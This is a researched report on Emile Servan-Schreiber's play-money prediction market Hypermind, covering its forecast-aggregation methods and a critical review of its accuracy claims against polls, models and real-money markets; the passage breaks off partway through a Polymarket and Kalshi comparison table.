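# Emile Servan-Schreiber on the accuracy of crowd forecasting, and Hypermind's track record

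## Servan-Schreiber, Hypermind and how they combine forecasts

Emile Servan-Schreiber is a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur who has run prediction markets since 2000. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens, and the price of a contract serves as a forecast. If a contract worth 100 points when a candidate wins and nothing when she loses trades at 67, the price implies that she has about a 67% chance of winning. Traders on the best-known prediction markets stake their own cash, but those on Servan-Schreiber's stake points, and he argues that this makes the forecasts no less accurate.

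Servan-Schreiber has a doctorate in cognitive psychology and used to work as a journalist and engineer, according to Chlorofil's *L’intelligence collective au service de l’éducation, de l’innovation et de la classe*, a French page for teachers. By Hypermind's own account, he and Maurice Balick built their first market, NewsFutures, in Annapolis, Maryland, in the spring of 2000, after reading an article by the economist Robin Hanson. NewsFutures opened in France, and USA Today's website later hosted an American version. By 2003 the drug maker Eli Lilly was sponsoring a market. The company took the name Lumenogic in 2010.

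Two years later the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked it to join the Good Judgment Project, the team he and Barbara Mellers led in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Servan-Schreiber co-wrote *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2016) with Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues. The paper reports the project's large experiment comparing ways to pool forecasts. Lumenogic launched a new market, Hypermind, in 2014, and the company now uses that name. In *Supercollectif* (2018), Servan-Schreiber wrote more broadly about group intelligence for French readers, including how a crowd can avoid conformism. In 2025 Hypermind spun out The Forecasting Machine, a tool that gathers current news and pools forecasts from several AI models instead of several hundred people.

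Servan-Schreiber argues that design, not money, makes a crowd accurate. In a Bloomberg Opinion article of July 8, 2026, he wrote that the big money in a real-money market is not always the smart money. Later that month, in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) wrote, "You don't need money to price the future." He grants that nothing in his figures shows that real money does harm, and says only that a crowd can be accurate without wagers. He has a commercial interest in that claim, since Hypermind's clients pay for forecasts from such a crowd.

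Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Mesures, démesures et modèles de l’intelligence collective*, a booklet based on a talk, insists that people have to organise collective intelligence and cannot improvise it. In a script for a Hypermind video, he also writes that a crowd can be smarter than its smartest member "when properly organized". Hypermind organises its crowds in two ways, with a market and with a kind of scored survey. Both depend on knowing who has been right before.

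### Scoring a probability

The standard measure is the Brier score. For each possible outcome, take the gap between the forecast probability and the truth (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it did not), square it, and add up the squares. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, work through a simple case. A forecaster who puts 70% on an event, and therefore 30% on its not happening, scores (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18 if it happens. If it does not, the score is (0.7 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.98. Lower is better: 0 is perfect and 2 is as bad as it gets. Answering 50% earns 0.5 either way, which makes 0.5 the mark to beat on yes-or-no questions. (Some platforms count only the "yes" term, and their scores come out half as large. Anyone comparing two published figures has to check which version each one uses.)

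Because errors are squared, forecasters who exaggerate their confidence score worse on average. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect an average score of 0.42 by saying 70%, 0.50 by saying 90%, and 0.60 by saying 100%.

Calibration is a separate test of whether stated probabilities match frequencies. A forecaster is well calibrated at 30% if, among all the events to which they gave a 30% chance, about 30 in every hundred happened.

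A forecaster can be well calibrated and still useless. If 50 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who said 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but has given no information about which events would happen, and has a Brier score of 0.5. Suppose another forecaster said 90% for half of the events and 10% for the rest, and 45 of the first group and five of the second happened. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but has a better Brier score, 0.18. A track record therefore needs to include both calibration and the Brier score.

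### The play-money market

Hypermind's public market opened in May 2014. Entry is free, and everyone starts with the same amount of play money, with no refills. Traders who forecast badly run out of points and drop out, while good forecasters grow richer and "gain influence", as Servan-Schreiber puts it. Each year the best traders share a few thousand euros in proportion to their profits. Over the 1,141 markets in his July 2026 report, Hypermind paid out €72,000, or about €63 a market.

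So some real money is involved, but traders don't bet their own. They can't lose money or buy more influence over the forecasts.

Trading in this market gives each trader a weight, so Hypermind does not need to calculate one. Suppose two traders start with 1,000 points each and disagree about an event whose contract costs 50. Each bets half her points, one for and one against, and the event happens. The first trader now has 1,500 points and the second has 500, so on the next question the first can trade three times as much and has more influence on the price. If they disagree again, each bets half her points at the same price, and the first is right again, they will have 2,250 and 250 points, a ratio of nine to one. After a few dozen questions, the price mostly reflects the views of people who have been right.

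Without the rule against refills, the second trader could top up to 1,000 points after every loss, and the ratio after two questions would be only 2.25 to one. A real-money market is closer to this case, because traders can always bring in fresh cash from a salary or a fortune made elsewhere. Winners still become richer relative to losers, but the size of a bet depends on how rich the trader is as well as how often she has been right. This is the point of Servan-Schreiber's line about big money and smart money.

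The argument is plausible but not conclusive. People dislike losing cash, so poor forecasters may bet small on a real-money market or avoid it, while the chance of a large profit gives good forecasters a reason to research their bets. We can find out which effect is larger only by running experiments.

Profit is also an imprecise measure of skill. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Crowd Prediction Systems* that a single large bet can account for much of a trader's gains or losses, whereas a single question can add at most 2 to a forecaster's total Brier score. A reckless trader who gets lucky early will have more influence than her skill justifies until she starts losing.

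Over enough questions, though, the market produces a usable ranking of its traders. Hypermind selects several hundred "champion forecasters" from the top of that ranking and sells clients access to the panel. This is the crudest form of weighting by track record, since everyone outside the panel gets a weight of zero.

### The prediction poll

Many people find it awkward to turn a belief into a buy or sell order. With this in mind, Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues (2021) considered a market but chose a prediction poll to forecast disease outbreaks with the help of public-health professionals. Their paper, *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, came from a team at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and Hypermind, and Servan-Schreiber and Balick are both co-authors. In a prediction poll, people state probabilities directly, and a formula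 combines them. It has little in common with an opinion poll, because nobody tries to make the participants representative.

Hypermind collects probability forecasts on a platform called Prescience. Participants give a probability to each possible answer and can revise it at any time. Every day the platform records each person's latest forecast, even if it was made on an earlier day. Once the answer is known, it calculates a Brier score for each daily forecast and compares it with the median score of the other participants that day. Participants gain points for beating the median and lose points for falling short of it. They receive the median score for the days before they join a question, so they have a reason to join as soon as they think they can do better than most. On questions with ordered answers, such as ranges of case counts, the scoring penalizes forecasts less the closer they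 are to the correct answer.

A market deals with old opinions automatically because the latest trade sets the price, and any trader who thinks the price isn't extreme enough can move it by trading. A poll has no trading, so the formula that combines the forecasts has to make both corrections. On Prescience, it does so in four steps.

The first is to give each forecaster a weight, with larger weights for people who have a good record and people who update often. Sell and colleagues describe the weights only in words, but they trace the algorithm to the Good Judgment Project, and papers from that project show how much such weights can differ. Dana and colleagues rated forecasters from 0.1 for the worst record to 1 for the best, then raised the rating to the fourth power. The best forecaster counted 10,000 times as much as the worst, and about eleven times as much as someone halfway between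 them. Atanasov and colleagues report that in the tournament's last season, the most accurate forecaster in the large team polls had about 16 times the weight of the median one. Frequent updating and the other factors mattered much less.

Next, the platform keeps only the most recent 30% of forecasts. A probability entered two months ago, before the latest case counts came out, is probably stale, but a smaller pool cancels out less of the random error in individual judgments. The right cut-off seems to depend on the crowd. When the Good Judgment Project fitted its cut-offs, it kept only the latest 20% of forecasts in its large team polls, but 73% in its teams of superforecasters (roughly the top 2% of participants) when it averaged their probabilities directly.

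The third step is a plain weighted average of what remains.

The fourth, extremizing, pushes that average away from 50%, because averaged probabilities tend to be too close to it. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain why in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. One reason is that the probability scale has limits. A person whose considered estimate is 95% can err upwards by five points at most, but downwards by far more, so random errors pull the average towards the middle. The other reason is that people sensibly make their estimates less extreme to allow for what they don't know. Suppose two forecasters hold different clues, each of which justifies 70% on its own. Both say 70%, so the average is 70%, but someone who held both clues would be right to go higher.

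For a yes-or-no question, the usual correction replaces the average *p* with

*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

When *a* is 1, the forecast doesn't change. When *a* is larger than 1, the forecast moves towards 0 or 100%, whichever is nearer, but a forecast of exactly 50% stays at 50%. The formula raises the odds to the power *a*.

If the two clues are independent and the event was a toss-up beforehand, their odds multiply. Each clue gives odds of 7 to 3, so together they give 49 to 9, or about 84%. The formula gives the same answer for *p* = 70% and *a* = 2. But if both forecasters based their forecasts only on the same newspaper article, 70% was already right, and the formula gives too high a probability.

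After entering a first forecast of their own, participants on Prescience see a simple average of the latest 30% of forecasts, without weights or extremizing. They never see the final combined forecast while they are forecasting. Sell and colleagues wanted people to know roughly where the crowd stood without showing them its best forecast.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people have forecast whether an event will happen. Seven of them said 40% weeks ago, before an important piece of news. The three latest forecasts are 60%, 70% and 80%, and their forecasters have weights of 1, 2 and 3. The platform keeps those three. Their weighted average is (1 × 60 + 2 × 70 + 3 × 80) / 6, or about 73%, and with *a* = 2 the last step raises this to about 88%.

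| Way of combining the forecasts | Result | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average of all ten | 49% | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Simple average of the latest three | 70% | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Weighted average of the latest three | 73% | 0.14 | 1.08 |
| Weighted average, then extremized | 88% | 0.03 | 1.56 |

Participants would see the 70% in the second row. Each step in this example moves the forecast further from 50%, which improves the score if the event happens and worsens it if it does not. Extremizing alone improves the score by about 0.11 in the first case and worsens it by about 0.48 in the second. Because the loss is about four times the gain, extremizing improves the average score only if events that the crowd puts at 73% happen more than about 81% of the time (the midpoint between 73% and 88%).

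Whether they do depends on the crowd, and can only be judged from its past forecasts or those of a similar crowd. Dana and colleagues took *a* = 2 from an earlier year of the tournament. For the last season, Atanasov and colleagues report fitted values of 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for superforecasters, which would turn the 73% here into 82% and 79%. The lower value for superforecasters suggests that their averages were less underconfident to begin with, and that a formula tuned on ordinary forecasters would have made those averages overconfident.

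## What experiments and tournaments found

### Play money against real money

Servan-Schreiber's case against real stakes began with a bet. In 2003 he was running NewsFutures on play money, while the economist Justin Wolfers held that such markets needed real money to forecast well. In his Bloomberg Opinion article *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) recalls challenging Wolfers on a Washington Post forum to bet a French wine against a Californian one. They used American football to settle the bet.

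In *Prediction Markets* (2004), Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues compared NewsFutures with TradeSports, a real-money exchange based in Ireland, on 208 National Football League games between September and December 2003. For each game they used the last price before noon on game day. A game drew about 100 traders on NewsFutures and about $7,500 of trades on TradeSports. They also entered both markets in an online contest in which 1,947 people gave probabilities for the same games.

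The two markets tied, each with a Brier score of 0.438 when their contest points are converted, against 0.453 for the average of the contestants' forecasts and 0.5 for saying 50% every time. Most games are close contests, so even good forecasts don't score far below 0.5. After 14 weeks, NewsFutures ranked 11th in the contest and TradeSports 12th. Servan-Schreiber's article gives their ranks at the end of the season seven weeks later, sixth and eighth, but the statistical tests don't cover those last games. A difference of two places means little. Over the first 14 weeks, the markets were less than 0.02 points a game apart, in a contest that awarded 96 points for a correct forecast of 90%.

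The comparison is limited to one season of one sport. Prices on the two sites differed by 3.4 points on average, so neither could have been much more accurate than the other. They may have been so close because information about football is plentiful. Fans study the teams for pleasure, reporters cover every injury, and bookmakers publish odds. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues think the small differences show that traders weren't simply copying those odds, but two crowds that started from the same odds and adjusted them a little could produce the same pattern.

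The researchers acknowledge that football tests how well a market weights opinions but hardly tests whether real money makes people search harder for information, because other people have already found and published it.

NewsFutures also gave more play money to anyone who ran low, so the result doesn't depend on Hypermind's no-refill rule. Some traders had built up as much as 20,000 times the starting allowance, and a top-up made little difference by comparison.

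Later comparisons of real-money and play-money markets disagree outside team sports. Gruca, Berg and Cipriano, in *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets*, describe a study by Rosenbloom and Notz that again found no significant difference on baseball, basketball and hockey. But the real-money market was significantly more accurate on whether the Dow Jones index would rise or fall that day. It also did better on a small mixed set of other events, including tennis, golf and politics. Rosenbloom and Notz suggested that when there are no published odds to consult, people with better information trade where they can make money from it.

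Gruca and colleagues then compared forecasts of the box-office takings of 19 films on the play-money Hollywood Stock Exchange and the Iowa Electronic Market, a university exchange that uses real money but caps each account at $500. The play-money forecasts missed by 31% on average and the real-money ones by 41%, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The Iowa traders were a weak comparison group, however, because in nine of the 19 markets they were all business students trading with $5 or $10 that the organizers had given them.

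Another result in the same paper is less favorable to Servan-Schreiber. If play money flows to people who forecast well, a play-money market should become more accurate as it ages. Gruca and colleagues checked 568 films on the Hollywood Stock Exchange from 1999 to 2002 and found no significant improvement. The average error was 37% in the first year and 36% in the last, so an open play-money market doesn't automatically improve with age. They suspect that newcomers offset whatever the veterans had learned, which is plausible, since membership grew from 350,000 in 1999 to over a million by 2003.

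Servan-Schreiber says of the football season that "money did not matter at all," which is a fair summary of that result. These studies don't settle whether money matters for questions on which nobody publishes odds, which include most of the questions clients would pay Hypermind to answer.

### Markets against polls

People chose whether to join NewsFutures or TradeSports, so the two crowds may have differed in more than their stakes. The Good Judgment Project avoided this problem when it compared prediction markets with prediction polls, because it assigned more than 2,400 people at random to trade in a market, to state probabilities alone, or to state them in a team. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* covers 261 geopolitical events over two seasons of this experiment. Teams had up to 15 members, according to Berger (2017) in *Scientists show prediction polls can outdo prediction markets*,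 and the researchers moved superforecasters out of the experiment at the end of each season.

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports that market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts in both seasons. Team polls overtook the market only after the researchers discounted old forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and pushed the combined forecasts closer to 0% or 100%.

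Pavel Atanasov, the lead author, put the improvement over the market at 10 to 20% in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*. One reason he gives is that about twenty questions were enough to show which forecasters deserved more weight. Another is that accurate forecasters tended to revise often and in small steps, a habit that an algorithm can use immediately but that a market reflects only once it has led to profit. He adds that traders were often bad at judging when to bet large amounts. Dana and colleagues also found that combining market prices with the probabilities people stated gave significantly better forecasts than prices alone, which suggests that prices leave out some information.

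None of this evidence tests the effect of real money. The project's traders also used play money, and active participants got gift certificates worth a few hundred dollars a season regardless of their accuracy. The experiment does show that hundreds of people will forecast carefully on those terms. Atanasov says it is unknown whether strong cash incentives and thousands of traders, instead of hundreds, would have made the market more accurate.

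The kind of market mattered as well. In this one, each trader needed another trader to take the opposite side, and with few people around the price could sit still while the news moved on. Robin Hanson had proposed a remedy, an automated market maker that always quotes a price. If traders hold *y* shares in "yes" and *n* in "no", a "yes" share costs

100 × e^(*y*/*b*) / (e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

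where a larger *b* makes the price move more slowly. The project set *b* at 250, so someone who bought 100 "yes" shares in a new market would push the price from 50 to about 60.

Atanasov and colleagues report a randomized test of the two market designs, with more than 1,300 traders and 147 questions. The automated market was more accurate, especially on questions with few traders and just after a question opened. The polls' lead over the older kind of market had been largest at the start of long questions, so part of that lead was probably due to the market's design.

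### Small crowds with good records

In the tournament's last season, the project had enough superforecasters to fill both a market and a set of team polls. Atanasov and colleagues compared these superforecasters with ordinary forecasters on 136 questions. They used the automated market and applied the full algorithm to the polls.

| System | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
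| Market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
| Team polls | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

The polls' advantage over the market, about 0.015, could easily be due to chance. The superforecasters' advantage over the larger crowds was three times as large, a 21% improvement, and was statistically significant. A simple average of the superforecasters' forecasts in the polls scored 15% better than the full algorithm did with ordinary forecasters. Choosing the right people improved accuracy more than using a sophisticated formula or choosing between a market and a poll.

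Of all the experimental results, this one gives the most support to Servan-Schreiber's case for track records, and to Hypermind's panel of champions.

The superforecasters weren't randomly assigned to markets or polls, though. Of the 107 who were active the season before, 85 chose the polls, so the comparison between markets and polls is weaker for them than for the ordinary crowd. The project also invited superforecasters to expenses-paid workshops, and many had spent a season or more working together in teams. Some of their advantage may come from that experience rather than from how they were selected.

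Hypermind identifies its champions by their market profits, but profits might reflect skill at trading rather than forecasting. Atanasov and colleagues found that superforecasters who had qualified through market earnings and later moved to polls did about as well as those who had qualified through polls, although only 21 people had come straight from the market. Among lower-ranked forecasters, earnings predicted the next season's ranking less reliably than Brier scores did. A firm choosing champions by profit would therefore do well to wait for several seasons of results.

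### The Johns Hopkins disease tournament

The main published test of Hypermind's own polling system was the tournament it ran for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security between January 2019 and March 2020. Sell and colleagues report that 562 volunteers answered at least one of 61 questions on 19 diseases, such as how many US states would have high flu activity. The best forecaster in each six-month round won $599. Hypermind's vetted forecasters were invited three weeks late, so the comparison between the crowd and its individual members uses only the 54 questions that opened after those invitations.

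| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average participant | 0.466 |
| Equal probabilities for every answer ("chance") | 0.465 |
| Plain average of everyone | 0.331 |
| Plain average of the latest 30% | 0.276 |
| Full algorithm | 0.245 |

The average participant did no better than someone who knew nothing and spread the probability evenly across the possible outcomes, but the simple average of the participants' forecasts beat all but six of them. People erred in different directions, and an average is usually less overconfident than the individual forecasts in it. Three people beat the average of the latest 30% of forecasts, and nobody beat the full algorithm.

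Moving from the plain average to the full algorithm improved the score by 0.086. Dropping stale forecasts accounts for 0.055 of that, nearly two thirds. The other 0.031 comes from weighting and extremizing together, and Sell and colleagues give no score for either step alone. So the tournament can't show how much it helped to give more influence to people who had been right before, which is the very thing Servan-Schreiber says makes crowds work. (Recency may do a little of that job by accident, since people who update often are more likely to be among the latest 30%, and they tend to be better forecasters.)

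Over all 61 questions the algorithm scored 0.238, 48% better than chance, and it did worse than chance on only six. Its probabilities were also well calibrated. But the chance score comes from giving every answer equal probability, which is easy to beat. Sell and colleagues didn't compare the crowd with epidemiological models or with a simple rule such as projecting recent case counts forward, and a health agency deciding whether to pay for a crowd would want those comparisons.

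In his article, Servan-Schreiber describes the participants as five hundred public-health professionals, joined by dozens of Hypermind's champions. But according to the paper, public-health professionals made up 54% of the 562 participants, or about 300 people, and 31% reported no health background. Hypermind's vetted forecasters numbered 132, which leaves only 430 others of any profession.

Those 132 were under a quarter of the participants but took five of the top ten places, and three of those five had reported no health-related background. Four of the top ten were public-health professionals, including the overall winner, who was also one of Hypermind's forecasters.

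#### COVID-19

The last round took place as COVID-19 was spreading, and many of its questions were about the disease. Sell and colleagues write that the crowd accurately predicted "explosive growth and spread", though some of its forecasts were quite uncertain, probably because early testing and reporting were poor. They give no separate score for the COVID-19 questions. They also concede that several tournament questions should have offered higher answer ranges. If the highest option is too low, forecasters can't show how bad they expect things to get.

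Servan-Schreiber writes that Tara Kirk Sell, who led the project, later told Congress that the crowd typically called outcomes about three weeks ahead. This is the best-known claim about the episode, but it isn't in the paper. Servan-Schreiber mentions it alongside the COVID-19 story and adds that three weeks is an eternity when infections are growing exponentially.

The figure of "roughly three weeks" may well describe the whole tournament, which included questions about 19 diseases. Half of the questions lasted a month or less, and on a typical question the right answer became the crowd's permanent favorite 42% of the way through, with about 18 days to go. Using averages instead of medians gives about 25 days. The three weeks are counted back from the date when the answer became known. Neither the paper nor the article reports a lead over epidemiologists or official warnings, though such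 a lead would have been much more impressive.

### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

Servan-Schreiber also writes in his article that superforecasters outperformed professional intelligence analysts by 30%. Berger gave the same figure in a University of Pennsylvania press release. The figure goes back at least to November 2013, when the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius, citing a participant in the project, wrote that its top forecasters had done about 30% better than analysts who could read secret intercepts.

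The usual evidence is a later study by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA program manager, and colleagues. On 139 questions from 2013 and 2014, they compared the Good Judgment Project with a prediction market in which intelligence analysts traded. The project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market.

That method combined forecasts from thousands of ordinary forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters, weighted them by past accuracy, expertise and psychological test results, and extremized the answer, so it didn't measure superforecasters alone. The problem came to light through *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022; the first two names are forum usernames), a review by the consultancy Arb Research. The review at first credited the result to superforecasters, and the reviewers corrected it after a reader objected.

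The reviewers' main criticism is that the study compared a sophisticated poll with a market. When the project's forecasters traded in a market, they did about as well as the analysts did in theirs, and the plain average of the project's forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. This suggests that polling the analysts and running their answers through the same algorithm might have closed much of the gap. Because nobody tried this, the reviewers can say only that the method of combining forecasts probably explains part of the 34.7%. One reader of the review noted that the analysts may also have been trading outside their specialties, in which case the market wasn't a test of expert opinion.

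In a reply from Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project, director Urtubey De Césaris and senior vice president Koehler concede that the winning method mixed both kinds of forecaster and that no data directly compare superforecasters with the analysts' market. They admit that imprecise wording on the company's website added to the confusion. They also note that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius published his column, so his figure may have come from another source.

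They do offer an indirect argument. In the following season, superforecasters trading in their own market were about as accurate as the mixed method that had beaten the analysts by 34.7% the year before, so the superforecasters' market might have beaten the analysts by as much. This is a reasonable guess, but it combines results from two years, only one of which includes the analysts' market.

The review thanks Servan-Schreiber for his comments, so it's a little surprising that his 2026 article gives the 30% figure without qualification. The accurate version would arguably have supported his argument better. He says in the same passage that the amateurs were not smarter than the professionals but "organized differently", and a large mixed crowd that wins with the help of a good algorithm is a better example of that than an elite that wins on talent.

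On the broader question of whether skilled generalists beat specialists, technicalities and colleagues found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. In that study, an unpublished extension of the Johns Hopkins work, the forecasters did about 3% better.

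## The market's record beside polls, models and rival platforms

### The 2014 midterms

Hypermind's public market was six months old when Americans voted in the November 2014 midterm elections. Newspapers and websites had begun to publish statistical models that use opinion polls to estimate each candidate's chance of winning, and Servan-Schreiber wanted to know whether his traders could beat them. Three days after the vote, *Prediction market beats midterm-election statistical models* (Servan-Schreiber, 2014) reported that the traders had beaten all but one of seven rivals, which included FiveThirtyEight, the New York Times and the Washington Post.

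The comparison covered six questions: which party would control the Senate, and who would win the Senate races in Iowa, Kansas, North Carolina, Colorado and Georgia. Servan-Schreiber picked those five races because models and pundits rated them the most undecided, according to his accompanying slides, *Comparative Results of Hypermind vs Models Predicting 2014 U.S. Midterm Elections* (2014). He used Hypermind's last price on the eve of the election and the models' forecasts on election day, so the models' forecasts were based on slightly newer information.

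Republicans won all six, and polls that understate a party in one state usually do so in others, so this is close to a single test. A forecaster who gave every Republican a 70% chance would have scored 0.18 on each question, and one who gave them all 60% would have scored 0.32. The first would look much better, but only for leaning the right way once. If the Democrats had won all six, the first forecaster would have scored worse than the second on every question.

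Hypermind's publication list, *Learn more about the science of collective intelligence*, includes a 2015 conference paper by Servan-Schreiber and Atanasov titled "Hypermind vs. Big Data: Collective Intelligence Still Dominates Electoral Forecasting". "Dominates" is too strong a word for evidence from six linked questions.

### Brexit and Trump

Two years later the market favored the losing side in two famous votes. In the week before Britain's referendum of June 2016, Hypermind's odds were about 5 to 1 against leaving the European Union, which implies a 17% chance of leaving. That forecast has a Brier score of 1.39, far worse than the 0.5 that a 50% forecast would have scored. The crowd on Good Judgment Open, a public site run by Good Judgment Inc., did a little better. According to the site's *Will a majority of voters in Britain's upcoming referendum elect to remain* (2016), its 1,740 forecasters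 finished at 25% for Leave. That forecast has a Brier score of 1.13.

The psychologist Dan Goldstein defended the markets in Decision Science News' *Prediction markets have to occasionally “get it wrong” to be calibrated*. He pointed out that if events priced at 10% never happened, the prices would be too high. He showed that Hypermind's prices had matched the actual frequencies well across close to 500 events. He also quoted Servan-Schreiber's observation that Brexit slightly improved the match, as though an unlikely event had been "long overdue".

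The statistician Andrew Gelman accepted that one set of odds and one result can't prove a market wrong. But he thought there was more evidence in this case, because the polls had consistently favored Leave while the markets continued to favor Remain. He was struck by how little the price moved in Servan-Schreiber's own graph of the final week.

Gelman attributed this to a feedback loop. Informed people distrust British polls, which have failed before, and have heard that markets capture the wisdom of crowds. When a new poll comes out, they check it against the market price of 5 to 1 and conclude that the price is about right. If traders reason the same way, their main evidence for the price is the price itself. He suspected the same had happened with Donald Trump's nomination.

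Gelman conceded that the argument wasn't conclusive, and a steady price could have other explanations. He included remarks from the economist David Rothschild, who thought traders had assumed that undecided voters would mostly choose Remain and that some people were overstating their support for Leave. Rothschild believed people had overstated their support for independence in the same way in Scotland in 2014. If he was right about the traders, they had a reason to discount the polls, even if it turned out to be a bad one.

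Goldstein and Gelman can both be right. A market can be well calibrated over 500 questions and still err systematically on the few where polls and prices disagree. If traders err by responding too slowly to news, a price rise this week should make another rise next week more likely. Anyone who spotted this pattern could profit from it, and on Hypermind would gain influence by doing so. Researchers could look for it in the trades Hypermind publishes.

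In the presidential election that November, Hypermind gave Trump more than a 25% chance for much of the final week, as Goldstein reported in *4:1 longshot Trump wins election* in Decision Science News. PredictIt, an American real-money market, had him at 25 to 30%, and FiveThirtyEight had him above 25%. The Princeton Election Consortium, a poll-based model, put Hillary Clinton at 99%. So did PollyVote, which averages polls, models, experts and markets.

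Atanasov and Regina Joseph scored several of the forecasts in Good Authority's *Which election forecast was the most accurate?* (2016). On the last day of the campaign, Good Judgment Open's forecast was the most accurate and Hypermind's came second, ahead of PredictWise (which pools prices from several markets, including Hypermind) and the models of Daily Kos and the Huffington Post. Good Judgment Open scored 0.56 and Hypermind 0.61 on the single-term version of the Brier score, equivalent to 1.12 and 1.22 on the scale used elsewhere in this report. These scores imply that Good Judgment Open gave Trump about a 25% chance and Hypermind about 22%.

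A gap of three percentage points on one event is very weak evidence of which crowd is better. In four swing states that all the forecasters covered, the two were virtually tied for first place. Atanasov and Joseph, who had both worked on the Good Judgment Project, warned against drawing strong statistical conclusions from one election. They attributed the models' poor performance mainly to overconfidence. The Huffington Post's model was the most accurate of all in Arizona and Iowa, which Trump also won, so a simple bias towards Democrats doesn't explain its failures elsewhere.

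### Four surprises against PredictIt and Betfair

In his Bloomberg article, Servan-Schreiber compares Hypermind's daily prices with those of PredictIt and Betfair, a large British betting exchange, on Brexit, Trump's nomination, Trump's election and Emmanuel Macron's 2017 victory in France. Hypermind was the smallest of the three and, he writes, the most accurate every time. On average it was 16% better than PredictIt and 17% better than Betfair. The day before the French runoff, the bookmaker Ladbrokes tweeted that Hypermind's odds had been the best guide throughout.

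He chose these four events because they were hard to predict and their outcomes shocked people. That choice favors whichever market was least confident in the favorites. If one market gives an upset a 20% chance and another gives it 27%, the second scores about 16% better when the upset happens. But if such upsets happen only a fifth of the time, the first market will have the better record in the long run. To tell whether a market was more accurate or just less confident, we would also need to see the elections that favorites won in the same years.

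Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds* that average daily Brier scores can also reward a flawed forecast. A forecast that jumps too far after each piece of news and then predictably falls back will get a better average if the jumps happen to point towards the eventual winner. This luck should cancel out across a thousand questions but may not across four.

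Sethi and colleagues instead asked how much money a trader would make by trusting a model and betting against the market. They applied this test to three models and a prediction market in the 2024 American elections. No model beat the market on the presidency, but some beat it convincingly on less visible races. All four of Servan-Schreiber's events were highly visible, so a market's success on them may not carry over to obscure ones.

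### Twelve years of markets

The accuracy report of July 2026 is much better evidence, because Servan-Schreiber didn't pick the events. He scored all 1,141 markets that Hypermind had settled with a clear winner since May 2014, which had 981,180 trades in total. About 70% were about elections and geopolitics, and 21% about economics and business. For each market he averaged the daily Brier scores, using the last price on days without trades, and then averaged across markets. "Chance" again means equal probabilities for every outcome, and the skill score is the proportion by which Hypermind's Brier score improved on that of chance.

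| Markets | Number | Hypermind's Brier score | Chance | Skill score | Right answer was the favorite for over half the market's life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,141 | 0.322 | 0.580 | 45.6% | 77.7% |
| Two outcomes | 694 | 0.249 | 0.500 | 50.2% | 84.1% |
| Three or more | 447 | 0.435 | 0.703 | 38.4% | 67.6% |

(Dividing 0.322 by 0.580 gives a skill score of 44.5%, not 45.6%. The published figure is probably an average of the markets' individual skill scores, and the difference is trivial.)

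A score of 0.249 is roughly what a forecaster would get by assigning a 65% probability to the right answer every time. That shows skill on questions that often ran for months or years. But as with the disease tournament, assigning equal probabilities to all answers is an easy benchmark to beat, and Servan-Schreiber doesn't compare the market with polls or bookmakers' odds.

He compares Hypermind with one other baseline, an imaginary forecaster who always puts 100% on "no". Questions about whether something will happen tend to resolve as "no", so a market might score well just by betting on the status quo. On the roughly 530 yes-or-no markets, 62% of which resolved as "no", this forecaster scored 0.767, worse than chance, while Hypermind scored 0.222. He concludes that Hypermind's accuracy doesn't come from status-quo bias and that its questions were contested.

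The baseline is too weak, since no sensible forecaster would put 100% on "no" every time. Doing so scores worse than chance unless at least 75% of the questions resolve "no". A fairer baseline would put 62% on "no" for every question and score about 0.47. Hypermind's 0.222 is less than half of that, even though this baseline has the advantage of using the 62% figure in advance, so the first conclusion holds. The second doesn't follow, because a mix of near-certain "no" questions and near-certain "yes" questions could also come out at 62% with no contested questions.

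Prices were also close to the actual frequencies of events on all four measures of calibration. Servan-Schreiber grouped trades by price, giving every market equal total weight. In groups five percentage points wide, the average gap between price and frequency was 0.96 points when larger groups counted for more and 1.06 when all groups counted equally. In groups one point wide, the gaps were 1.45 and 2.65. Wider groups produce smaller gaps partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out inside them.

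In his Bloomberg article, Servan-Schreiber overstates how closely Hypermind's probabilities match outcomes, writing that its calibration holds "at every probability level with 99.4% accuracy". That would mean an error of 0.6 points, but the smallest error in his report is 0.96. An average error also can't establish how well calibrated the market is at every level. The larger problem is that many readers will take "accuracy" to mean that the market is right 99.4% of the time. By the report's own rough measure, it is right 77.7% of the time.

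### Polymarket and Kalshi

The report's title puts Hypermind "at par" with Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest real-money prediction markets. The three have listed very few identical questions, so Servan-Schreiber used data from Brier.fyi, an independent project, on 259 Polymarket and 183 Kalshi markets with close counterparts on other platforms. He compared the single-term Brier scores of prices halfway through each market's life. Since sports are hard to predict and Hypermind has few sports markets, he also recalculated the rivals' scores as if they had Hypermind's mix of topics.

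| | Hypermind | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own mix of topics | 0.119 | 0.165 | 0.199 |
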